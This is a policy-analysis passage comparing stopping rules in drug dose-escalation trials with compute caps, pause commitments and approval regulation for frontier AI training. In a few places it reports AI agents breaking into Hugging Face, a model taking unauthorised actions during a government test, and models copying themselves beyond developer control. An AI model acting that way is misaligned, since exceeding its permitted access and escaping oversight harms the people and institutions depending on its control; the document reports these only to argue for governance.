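| Time since the three patients started dose 3 | Weight of each | Estimate for dose 3 | Estimate for dose 4 | Next patients get |
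|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1/6 | 20% | 33% | Dose 3 |
| 2 months | 1/3 | 19% | 32% | Dose 3 |
| 3 months | 1/2 | 18% | 30% | Dose 4 |
| 6 months | 1 | 15% | 27% | Dose 4 |

If the trial had counted patients with no dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) so far as having finished without one, it would have moved up to dose 4 after one month. The weighted version moves up after three months. But several people will already have taken dose 4 by the sixth month. If one of the three earlier patients has a DLT that month and the other two stay well, the estimated risk of a DLT at dose 4 rises to 38 percent, not counting any results from dose 4 itself.

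The weights are also appropriate only if DLTs are equally likely at any time in the window. If most occur in the last month, a patient who has been well for five months provides very little evidence that the dose is safe, yet counts as five sixths of an observation. Statisticians can choose other weights if they know when to expect DLTs, but they usually don't know this in a first trial.

Chapple and colleagues propose a simpler version that a doctor can work out by hand. Each unfinished patient counts as a fraction of a DLT, and the fraction shrinks as time passes. With their usual settings and a target of one third, a patient halfway through the window counts as 0.19 of a DLT. Their design keeps enrolling patients at the current dose but doesn't move up until at least three have completed the window there. In simulations with a six-month window, trials took a year and a half on average,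 compared with about four years for a similar design that waited for every cohort to finish. The faster design found the right dose 53 percent of the time, versus 57 percent for the slower one.

The equivalent for compute would let developers train more models under the present cap while the regulator watched for incidents involving the first ones. A model three months into a one-year window would count as a quarter of an observation. Even a quarter may be too much, because the later months may well be more dangerous. A drug stays the same while doctors watch the patient, but people keep giving a released model new tools and finding new ways to misuse it.

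### London, 2006

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in London became the first people to be given TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It works by strongly activating T cells, which help direct the immune system. The men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of a dose that had caused no apparent harm in monkeys.

Staff gave the infusions minutes apart. Within about 90 minutes all six men were having severe reactions, as their T cells released large amounts of inflammatory proteins. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* reports that all six developed acute respiratory distress and needed intensive care. Nobody died, but some had permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land?*, a history of research on antibodies.

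The animal tests had misled the investigators because the drug's target on T cells differs between monkeys and people. But according to the review *TGN1412*, the monkeys had released low levels of the same kind of proteins, which should have prompted more caution, and the developers had done too few tests on human cells.

No escalation rule could have helped, because the harm came at the first dose. If a rule about timing within the cohort had required staff to give one man the drug and wait a few hours, the other five would have been spared.

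### Rennes, 2016

BIA 10-2474, a drug meant to treat pain and anxiety by blocking the enzyme FAAH, failed much later in its trial. Healthy volunteers in Rennes, France, had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams, and *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) reports no serious adverse events among them. The investigators then gave other groups repeated daily doses, raising the amount from group to group. Six people in the group on the highest daily dose, 50 milligrams, had serious adverse events after five or six days, and one of them died a week after going into hospital.

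Each daily dose was half the largest single dose that people had tolerated, but the doses added up to 250 milligrams over five days. The clean single-dose results did not show that repeated doses were safe. AI testers could make the same mistake if they watched a model for an hour at a time and its users then ran it for weeks.

The man who later died went into hospital on the evening of 10 January. The next morning, staff gave the other five volunteers another dose. French health inspectors later criticised the trial centre for not finding out more about his condition first. By then, the protocol's rules for raising the dose no longer mattered. The trial lacked someone who would suspend dosing overnight because of one unexplained illness.

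Here too, animals had shown signs of harm. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a review of such drugs, notes that several animals died as researchers raised the dose to find the highest tolerable level, and that some were weak and unsteady even below toxic doses.

### The European reforms

After the London trial, an expert group led by Sir Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations, which European regulators later adopted, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*. The European Medicines Agency issued guidance on first-in-human trials in 2007 and revised it after the Rennes trial. The revision took effect in February 2018, as *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* records.

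Investigators now normally give one person the drug first and wait before treating the rest of the cohort, a practice called *sentinel dosing*. When choosing the starting dose, they are also supposed to consider the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, not only the highest dose that did not harm animals. The protocol must state in advance what will stop dosing, including the rule about one serious reaction or two severe ones.

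A regulator could adapt sentinel dosing to compute by letting one developer train at the new cap and testing that model before the others began. Under *Rolling Thresholds*, every company starts training at the new size on 1 January, which is how the London trial treated its volunteers. Letting one company go first would delay the others by several months and give it a head start, so the regulator might choose the company by lottery and forbid it to sell the model until its rivals had caught up. The idea is conjecture, like the earlier adaptations, and it would not protect against dangers that appear late. But it is cheap compared with training extra models, because it changes only the order of runs that developers already want to make.

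### Who can stop a trial

Many people can stop a drug trial, most without anyone else's agreement. A patient can leave at any time, and a doctor can stop treating a patient. A safety review committee, often made up of investigators and the company's own staff, looks at the results before each dose increase and can refuse it. The company can suspend its own trial. An ethics committee, which must approve the protocol before anyone takes the drug, can withdraw its approval. In the United States, the FDA can impose a *clinical hold*, and the trial can't resume until the agency lifts it.

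A regulator can also stop trials that have had no problems. *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279* reports that the FDA put all studies of FAAH inhibitors on hold after the death in Rennes. The trial it describes, in social anxiety, was paused from January to December 2016. *A Personal Retrospective*, by a researcher in the field, says that Johnson & Johnson and Pfizer also suspended trials of their own drugs.

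*Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that after nearly 18 months, American and European regulators blamed a toxic effect specific to BIA 10-2474, and that hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm. The hold on other FAAH inhibitors therefore delayed several harmless drugs by about a year. It was still reasonable, because in January 2016 nobody could tell whether the danger came from BIA 10-2474 alone or from FAAH inhibitors in general.

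### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the nearest thing to a trial protocol that an AI company has published. Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to train larger models outran its ability to make them safe. It set out what it would do if a model triggered one of its tests:

- If the protections for the next safety level are ready, activate them before training continues.
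- If they aren't, pause training and analyse how dangerous the model is.
- If the test was too cautious, write new tests and update the policy before resuming.
- If the model is close to the danger level, don't resume until the company has defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model is already past that level, lock down access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at once, and have senior executives decide whether to delete them.
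- If a model in use proves more capable than the tests had shown, stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for an emergency.

These steps cover most of what stopping means in a trial. Pausing training corresponds to stopping escalation, and refusing new customers corresponds to partly suspending dosing. Deleting the weights has no close equivalent, since a doctor can't take back a dose. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Few drug protocols need to mention this, but it matters a great deal for a company with investors.

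However, Anthropic's own staff would have carried out every step, so the company that wanted to continue would also have been the one to find that a test was "too cautious". Similarly, the review committee in the rViscumin trial struck out an old DLT and then raised the dose. Anthropic's board had to approve the resulting change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards a catastrophe, Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments.

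### The policy now in force

Version 3.4 contains no unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic explains that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Its remaining commitments on delay depend on its competitors:

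| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own reduction of risk matches or exceeds theirs |
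| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The first commitment tends to expire because delaying uses up the lead that the commitment requires. A company four months ahead could wait at most about four months. The second lapses as soon as one serious competitor is careless. The most likely situation is probably a close race in which at least one company has weak protections, and the policy requires no delay in that case. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover.

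The policy requires the company to publish its Risk Reports and explain in them why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the company has a highly capable model and removes important information from the public version of a report, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

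In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a company meets this threshold if it observes AI helping to double the pace of progress, or expects it to. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. It wrote in its filing that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators, and that it has in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards. Late toxicity creates the same problem in dose-escalation trials, and acting on a forecast is a sensible response to it. But Zinner notes that outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company hasn't published enough of the evidence.

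The threshold is also hard to apply, whereas oncologists can usually agree on how many patients have had a DLT. METR, which reviewed the company's August report, calculated from the unpublished figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. It thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

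### Pauses in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, but no escalation rule appears to have required it. OpenAI paused for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic then revealed it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Both companies paused after something had gone wrong, as investigators do when they suspend dosing.

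OpenAI also introduced something close to a formal rule. Its new monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and to pause the activity automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. In Rennes, a similar rule against further doses while an illness remained unexplained would have spared five people their last dose.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are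 rarely more than a few months apart. But if training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it grows by only about 20 percent in six weeks, less than the smallest step in the modified Fibonacci series.

The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, but its announcement includes no standard for outsiders to judge that progress. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. A company that announces a pause could at least say which results would end it.

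### Stopping together

If a pause by one company mainly helps its rivals, the natural answer is for all of them to pause at once. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, didn't believe the proposal was a genuine call to slow down. The later delay is some evidence against his view, although six weeks is a small sacrifice.

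More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies have since signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Amodei goes further in his November essay, arguing that the law should block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. He still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly a floor, with states free to set stricter rules. Letting states do so would bring AI a little closer to drug trials, where several authorities can each say no.

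Existing European law comes fairly close to providing for a hold on release. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. But this power covers only the European market. A company could keep training the model and using it internally, which is where some of the most serious dangers would arise. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would cover training itself, because it bans runs above a fixed size and tracks the chips needed for them.

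### Rules that their authors can rewrite

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years, and several of the changes removed or weakened a promise. In March 2025 it dropped a 2023 commitment to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied the standard to a released model. In February 2026 it dropped the general promise to pause. Under the July 2026 version, the research threshold isn't met if AI is speeding up research but other factors keep overall progress from accelerating.

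Each change has a plausible reason. But outsiders can't rely on a rule that the company can rewrite whenever it is about to disadvantage the company, even if every revision is honest.

The case for flexibility is still serious. Anthropic decided in 2024 that the autonomous abilities in its original threshold didn't call for the stricter protections it had attached to them, so a binding rule might have stopped training because of a test that no longer tracked any danger. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Some revisions made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that let the Trust demand an outside review and approve the choice of reviewer. The company also paused twice in 2026 under a policy that says little about when it must pause. Since April, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but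 that freedom is useful only if its leaders are cautious.

Drug developers can rewrite their protocols too, but they can add urgent protections more easily than they can loosen limits. If patients are in immediate danger, investigators can change the protocol at once and tell the authorities afterwards. Any other substantial change, such as allowing a higher dose, needs prior approval from an ethics committee and usually a regulator as well. Anthropic uses the same procedure for every change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the public may learn of it only on the day it takes effect.

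An AI company could adopt the drug developers' arrangement without waiting for a law. It could tighten its rules whenever it liked, but loosen them only with the consent of an outside body, after a notice period, and never for a model already under test. This would let the company correct a bad threshold, but it would have to argue for the change before it knew which of its models would benefit. The outside body would need the power to refuse, as an ethics committee has, and members whose income doesn't depend on its decisions. Pressure from competitors could still lead the company's board to abolish this voluntary arrangement, whereas the company couldn't lift a hold imposed by a regulator.

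## Who bears the harm and whether it can be undone

A rule for stopping is useful only if there is still someone to protect. Investigators in a dose-escalation trial knowingly give people doses that may injure them, and the ethical case for this rests on five premises:

1. Only a few people take each new dose.
2. They accept the risk themselves, or a parent accepts it for them.
3. Any harm stays with the people who took the drug.
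4. Investigators can stop dosing, and stopping limits the harm.
5. One sponsor, the company responsible for the trial, controls who gets the drug.

If all five premises hold, the worst likely result of a wrong decision is that a few people who knew the risk are injured and the trial ends. All five are harder to satisfy in AI training, some much more than others.

### Exposure and consent

In a dose-escalation trial, a few patients take a new dose at a time, so if one is injured, the trial can stop before others receive that dose. A developer can limit ordinary AI harms such as fraud in the same way, by offering a new model to a thousand customers before offering it to a million. But an engineered pandemic or an AI takeover could reach everyone at about the same time, leaving no later group to protect.

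Most of the people at risk from a large training run have not agreed to it. Customers accept a developer's terms for their own use of a model, but other people at risk may have accepted no terms at all. Medicine has rules for people who can't consent. The FDA's *Considerations for the Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials* (2015), which covers cell and gene therapies, explains that children may join a risky trial only if the expected benefit to the children themselves, without counting any benefit to future patients, justifies the risk, the balance of benefit and risk is at least as good as that of the alternatives, and their parents give permission.

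A regulator that applied the same standard to the public would ask whether a larger training run was likely to leave the people at risk better off, including those who would never use the model. Some runs might pass, since nearly everyone could gain from new medicines. Neither a developer's profits nor a country's prestige would count. An elected government could give permission for its own citizens, somewhat as a parent does for a child, but it has no such authority over foreigners who would bear the same risk.

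Harm from a drug usually falls only on the patient. Some gene therapies can be an exception because they use a virus to carry a gene into the body, and the FDA warns that patients may shed viral particles that could infect other people. Harm from AI normally reaches people other than the user. For example, the victim of a fraud or a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker.

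### Approval without a fixed product

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether drug-style approval could work for the most advanced AI models. Carpenter has also written a history of the FDA, and the paper is unusually specific about what makes drug regulation possible. They define *approval regulation* as a system in which a regulator requires tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. Companies test carefully because they need approval, and the regulator can insist on good tests because it can refuse approval.

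An approval system needs a clearly defined product. A drug regulator approves a molecule, which stays the same wherever doctors prescribe it. An AI model changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. It is therefore unclear when a modified model should need a new approval. Evidence about AI models is also harder to combine. Regulators can combine evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but a thousand AI incidents may involve many different versions of a model.

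A compute gate partly avoids this problem because it regulates a training run, which has a size and a starting date. It doesn't help with later modifications. The company that deploys a model may not be the one that trained it. No single sponsor then controls the product, and the deploying company may lack both the expertise and the access to test it properly.

The harms are also less familiar than a drug's side effects. Regulators may be able to list a danger but not give it a probability, which economists call *Knightian uncertainty*. They may also fail to imagine the danger at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Any list of results that block a compute increase would have the same weakness, because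 people can only list what they have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that a regulator shouldn't impose the strictest possible rule merely because someone can describe the end of the world. They say it should consider how people would respond to the danger.

Carpenter and Ezell's point about failed products matters most for a compute gate. Hardly anyone would want to steal a drug that failed its trials, but a model that fails its safety tests may be exactly what a criminal or a hostile government wants. Approval before sale would then come too late, so they raise the possibility of requiring it before a large training run. They also call the risks from these models "highly diffusive and contagious", a property that makes common international rules far more important for AI than for drugs.

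Enforcement is difficult even in medicine. Drug companies promised 85 follow-up studies for medicines that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of them. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing comparable existed for AI.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, but don't call such regulation impossible. In their view, the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of both large samples and established warning signs of catastrophe. Approval could still make companies test more than they would choose to, because the regulator's standard is usually higher than the company's own. A company that needs approval for its next product also has a reason to behave well now. Very large training runs use so much computing power that data centre operators could notice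 unreported ones.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments might begin with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, and learn from them. American drug law developed this way. A 1906 law let the government remove drugs only after they were on sale, and review before sale was not required until the 1930s. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI approval, recounts that the 1938 drug law followed the deaths of more than 100 people from a medicine containing antifreeze. They acknowledge that learning gradually is dangerous when the worst harms may be hard to recover from, and this seems the weakest part of their programme.

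### A treatment nobody can take back

Defenders of a stepped compute cap can reply that doctors also escalate doses of treatments they can't withdraw. Many gene therapies are given as a single infusion of a virus that can't be removed afterwards, and its effects may last for life. Researchers are still allowed to run dose-escalation trials of these therapies, so irreversibility alone can't rule out escalation.

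The hardest case for this reply is the trial reported in *Safety and efficacy of gene replacement therapy for X-linked myotubular myopathy (ASPIRO)* (Shieh, Kuntz and colleagues, 2023). The boys in the trial all needed ventilators because of an inherited muscle disease. About half of boys with the usual form of the disease die before they are 18 months old. With their parents' consent, seven received a lower dose and 17 a higher one, about 2.7 times as large.

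Three of the 17 boys who received the higher dose died, all with liver failure. The investigators had some reason for confidence in that dose. Shieh, Bönnemann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Re*, a letter to a journal, that healthy primates had tolerated more than twice as much without liver damage. An independent committee had also reviewed the earlier patients before the investigators expanded the trial at the higher dose.

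The FDA halted the trial after the first death, in May 2020, but the other two boys had already received their infusions. Liver problems had appeared within three or four weeks of treatment, while the first two deaths came months after it. Drugs that suppress the immune system, which have helped with liver damage in other gene therapy trials, had no apparent benefit.

In December 2020, the FDA let the trial resume at the lower dose only, with closer monitoring of the liver and drugs to prevent or treat problems with bile flow. Six boys had received that dose and survived. The seventh boy, treated after the restart, died, and the FDA halted the trial again in September 2021. By the calculation in the previous section on clean results, six survivors out of six were compatible with a death rate as high as 39 percent, though the result had seemed reassuring.

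All four boys who died had shown signs of poor bile flow before treatment. They still met the entry criteria, which were written with a different liver disease in mind, one already associated with the condition. The investigators looked for the harm they knew about, and AI testers have to do the same.

The treatment also did a great deal of good. Sixteen of the 24 treated boys came off their ventilators, although one later needed some support again, and several learned to walk. None of the 14 boys in an untreated comparison group came off theirs, and three died. The groups were small and not properly randomised, so the death rates prove little. Still, a parent could reasonably have accepted the risk even knowing about the four deaths among the treated boys.

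The eventual remedy was a different product. In April 2026, Astellas, which owned the treatment, announced that it had halted work on it and moved resources to a successor (*Notice Regarding Impairment Loss and Extraordinary Losses in Non-consolidated Financial Results (J-GAAP)*, 2026). BioSpace's *Astellas Partners with Kate Therapeutics in Gene Therapy, After Four Patient Deaths* reports that the newer approach is meant to use much less virus. The first child has received the successor in a trial for boys under three, according to Muscular Dystrophy UK's *First patient receives treatment in new gene therapy trial for XLMTM* (2026).

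Patients have also died in gene therapy trials other than ASPIRO. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger died four days after receiving the highest of six dose levels in one such trial. *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects* notes that another patient survived the same dose. FDA inspectors found that the researchers had enrolled ineligible patients and failed to report important safety information, according to *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy*. More recently, the review *AAV-Based Gene Therapy* counted about 16 deaths after intravenous treatment with the type of virus used in ASPIRO, typically at high doses. Researchers have continued because most side effects are mild and the diseases are severe.

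The reply therefore succeeds, but only by relying on the other premises. Doctors may give a sick child an irreversible treatment because the child could benefit, the parents agree, and the damage will almost certainly be limited to the child's body. The FDA considers the risks of most such trials unacceptable for healthy volunteers, partly because the effects may be permanent. Most of the public are in a similar position to healthy volunteers when a developer runs dangerous training, but they haven't agreed to the risk.

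### Deleting a model

A newly trained model is in one way easier to undo than a gene therapy, because a developer that holds the only copies of the weights can delete them. This becomes permanently impossible once a copy leaves the developer's control, whether because someone steals it, the developer publishes it, or the model copies itself elsewhere.

After that, the comparison reverses. A virus given to one child normally stays in that child, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more copies. A drug is also easier to recall than a model. In 1937, the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find a poisonous medicine, and they recovered the remaining 234 gallons. Nobody could drink the bottles they found, whereas destroying 99 of 100 copies of a model achieves very little if the person with the last one can replace the rest.

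ASPIRO suggests that regulators should allow time for late warnings before an irreversible step. A developer could keep a new model on its own secure computers for months before publishing the weights, even if the model passed every early test. But the weights could be stolen during that time. If the chance of theft were 1 percent a month, a model kept for two years would have a 21 percent chance of being stolen. When the theft of a model would be catastrophic and the developer can't secure it, the only dependable protection is not to train it. This is the best argument for a gate on compute rather than on release alone.

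### Training, internal use and release

A compute gate acts before training starts, but people can suffer harm at several later points:

| Stage | How outsiders could suffer harm | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model reaches other computers, or someone steals it | Almost everything, if no copy has left |
| Internal use | The model acts outside its permitted limits, or helps build something more dangerous | Access to the model, but not its past actions or what staff have learned from it |
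| Release on the developer's servers | Customers misuse the model, or it acts harmfully for them | Future access, but not harm already done |
| Publication of the weights | Anyone modifies and uses a copy | Almost nothing |

A regulator that refuses permission to train a model prevents harm from it at every stage. Once the regulator gives permission, a gate based only on compute has no further effect on that model. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, after the decision to train had been made.

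*Certified Safe* tries to cover the whole sequence, using aircraft certification as its main model. Before starting a run above a large compute threshold, a developer would need authorisation and have to supply a timetable, forecasts of the model's abilities and proof of security. During supervised training, the regulator would set the requirements for deployment and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. Permission to deploy would come with conditions that continued afterwards.

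The first practical difficulty the proposal lists is deployment without permission, including inside the company. A drug company gains little by secretly giving its staff an unapproved cancer drug, but an AI developer may gain more from using a model internally than from selling it, because the model can speed up work on the next one. Approval to train should therefore come with rules on what the developer may do with the model before release, and inspectors should be able to check that the developer follows them.

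### If one developer stops

When a drug sponsor stops a trial because of injuries, its rivals don't normally give the same drug at a higher dose. A patent usually prevents them, and the injuries are a warning. But an AI developer that stops scaling up may lose customers, researchers and investors to a rival that trains the larger model. Anthropic gives a version of this argument for no longer promising to pause alone.

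Being overtaken by a rival does no harm in itself. Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's has a 5 percent chance. If both go ahead and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9 percent. If the careful developer stops and the rival carries on as planned, the chance is 5 percent. Stopping raises the overall risk only if it pushes the rival's risk above 6.9 percent, or if the careful developer's model would have helped protect people from the rival's.

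The rival might use its new revenue to train a larger model sooner, or the careful developer might miss a chance to use its own model to find security flaws before attackers do. But a rival under less pressure might take more care, and *Certified Safe* cites intense competition as a reason companies skimp on safety. Nobody seems to know which effect is larger, so neither side should treat the matter as settled.

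A national gate would solve the problem among companies in one country, but not between countries. Carpenter and Ezell warn that laxer countries might attract laboratories and data centres. They also point out that drug regulation didn't follow this pattern. Europe long had weaker approval rules than the United States, then moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider its rules stricter. This is mildly encouraging, but a drug company has to satisfy American regulators to sell in America, whereas a foreign government could use a dangerous model without selling it to anyone.

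### The case against a drug-style gate

A critic could accept nearly everything in Carpenter and Ezell's analysis and still conclude that an approval gate would make matters worse. It would bind the developers that obey it, who are probably the most careful and the easiest to watch, and the lead would pass to developers abroad or in hiding. The regulator would approve models using tests that can't detect rare or unimagined dangers, and its approval would encourage people to trust those models too much. Compliance would also favour large companies, since Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few firms.

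Delay also harms people. More than four and a half years passed between the second halt to ASPIRO and the announcement that a child had received the successor treatment. Some boys born in that time will have died who might have lived with treatment. If larger AI models would speed up medical research, holding them back could lead to far more deaths, and nobody could identify the people who died. On this view, a compute gate would have all the drawbacks of drug regulation without the large trials and familiar harms that justify them.

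This argument is powerful against a gate that covers too many models, treats a clean test as proof of safety or ignores foreign developers, but much weaker against having any gate at all. Without a gate, the tests would be just as poor and nobody would have the authority to act on a bad result. A regulator can treat a clean result as weak evidence and still block a model that fails. It can also limit the gate to the largest training runs, which small companies can't afford anyway. The usual alternatives, lawsuits and recalls, come after the harm, which can work for a bad medicine but not for a model that thousands of strangers have copied.

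The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer, because a strict gate in one country could increase the total risk if a rival is close behind and refuses to join. A shared gate would be much better, and it is conceivable because enormous training runs are hard to hide. Even without an agreement, it would be sensible to keep the power to block a model but raise the standard for using it. For example, if stopping a domestic model would increase the risk of catastrophe from a foreign one from 5 to 6 percent, stopping it would still lower the total risk if the domestic model's own chance of causing a catastrophe was more than about 1 percent.
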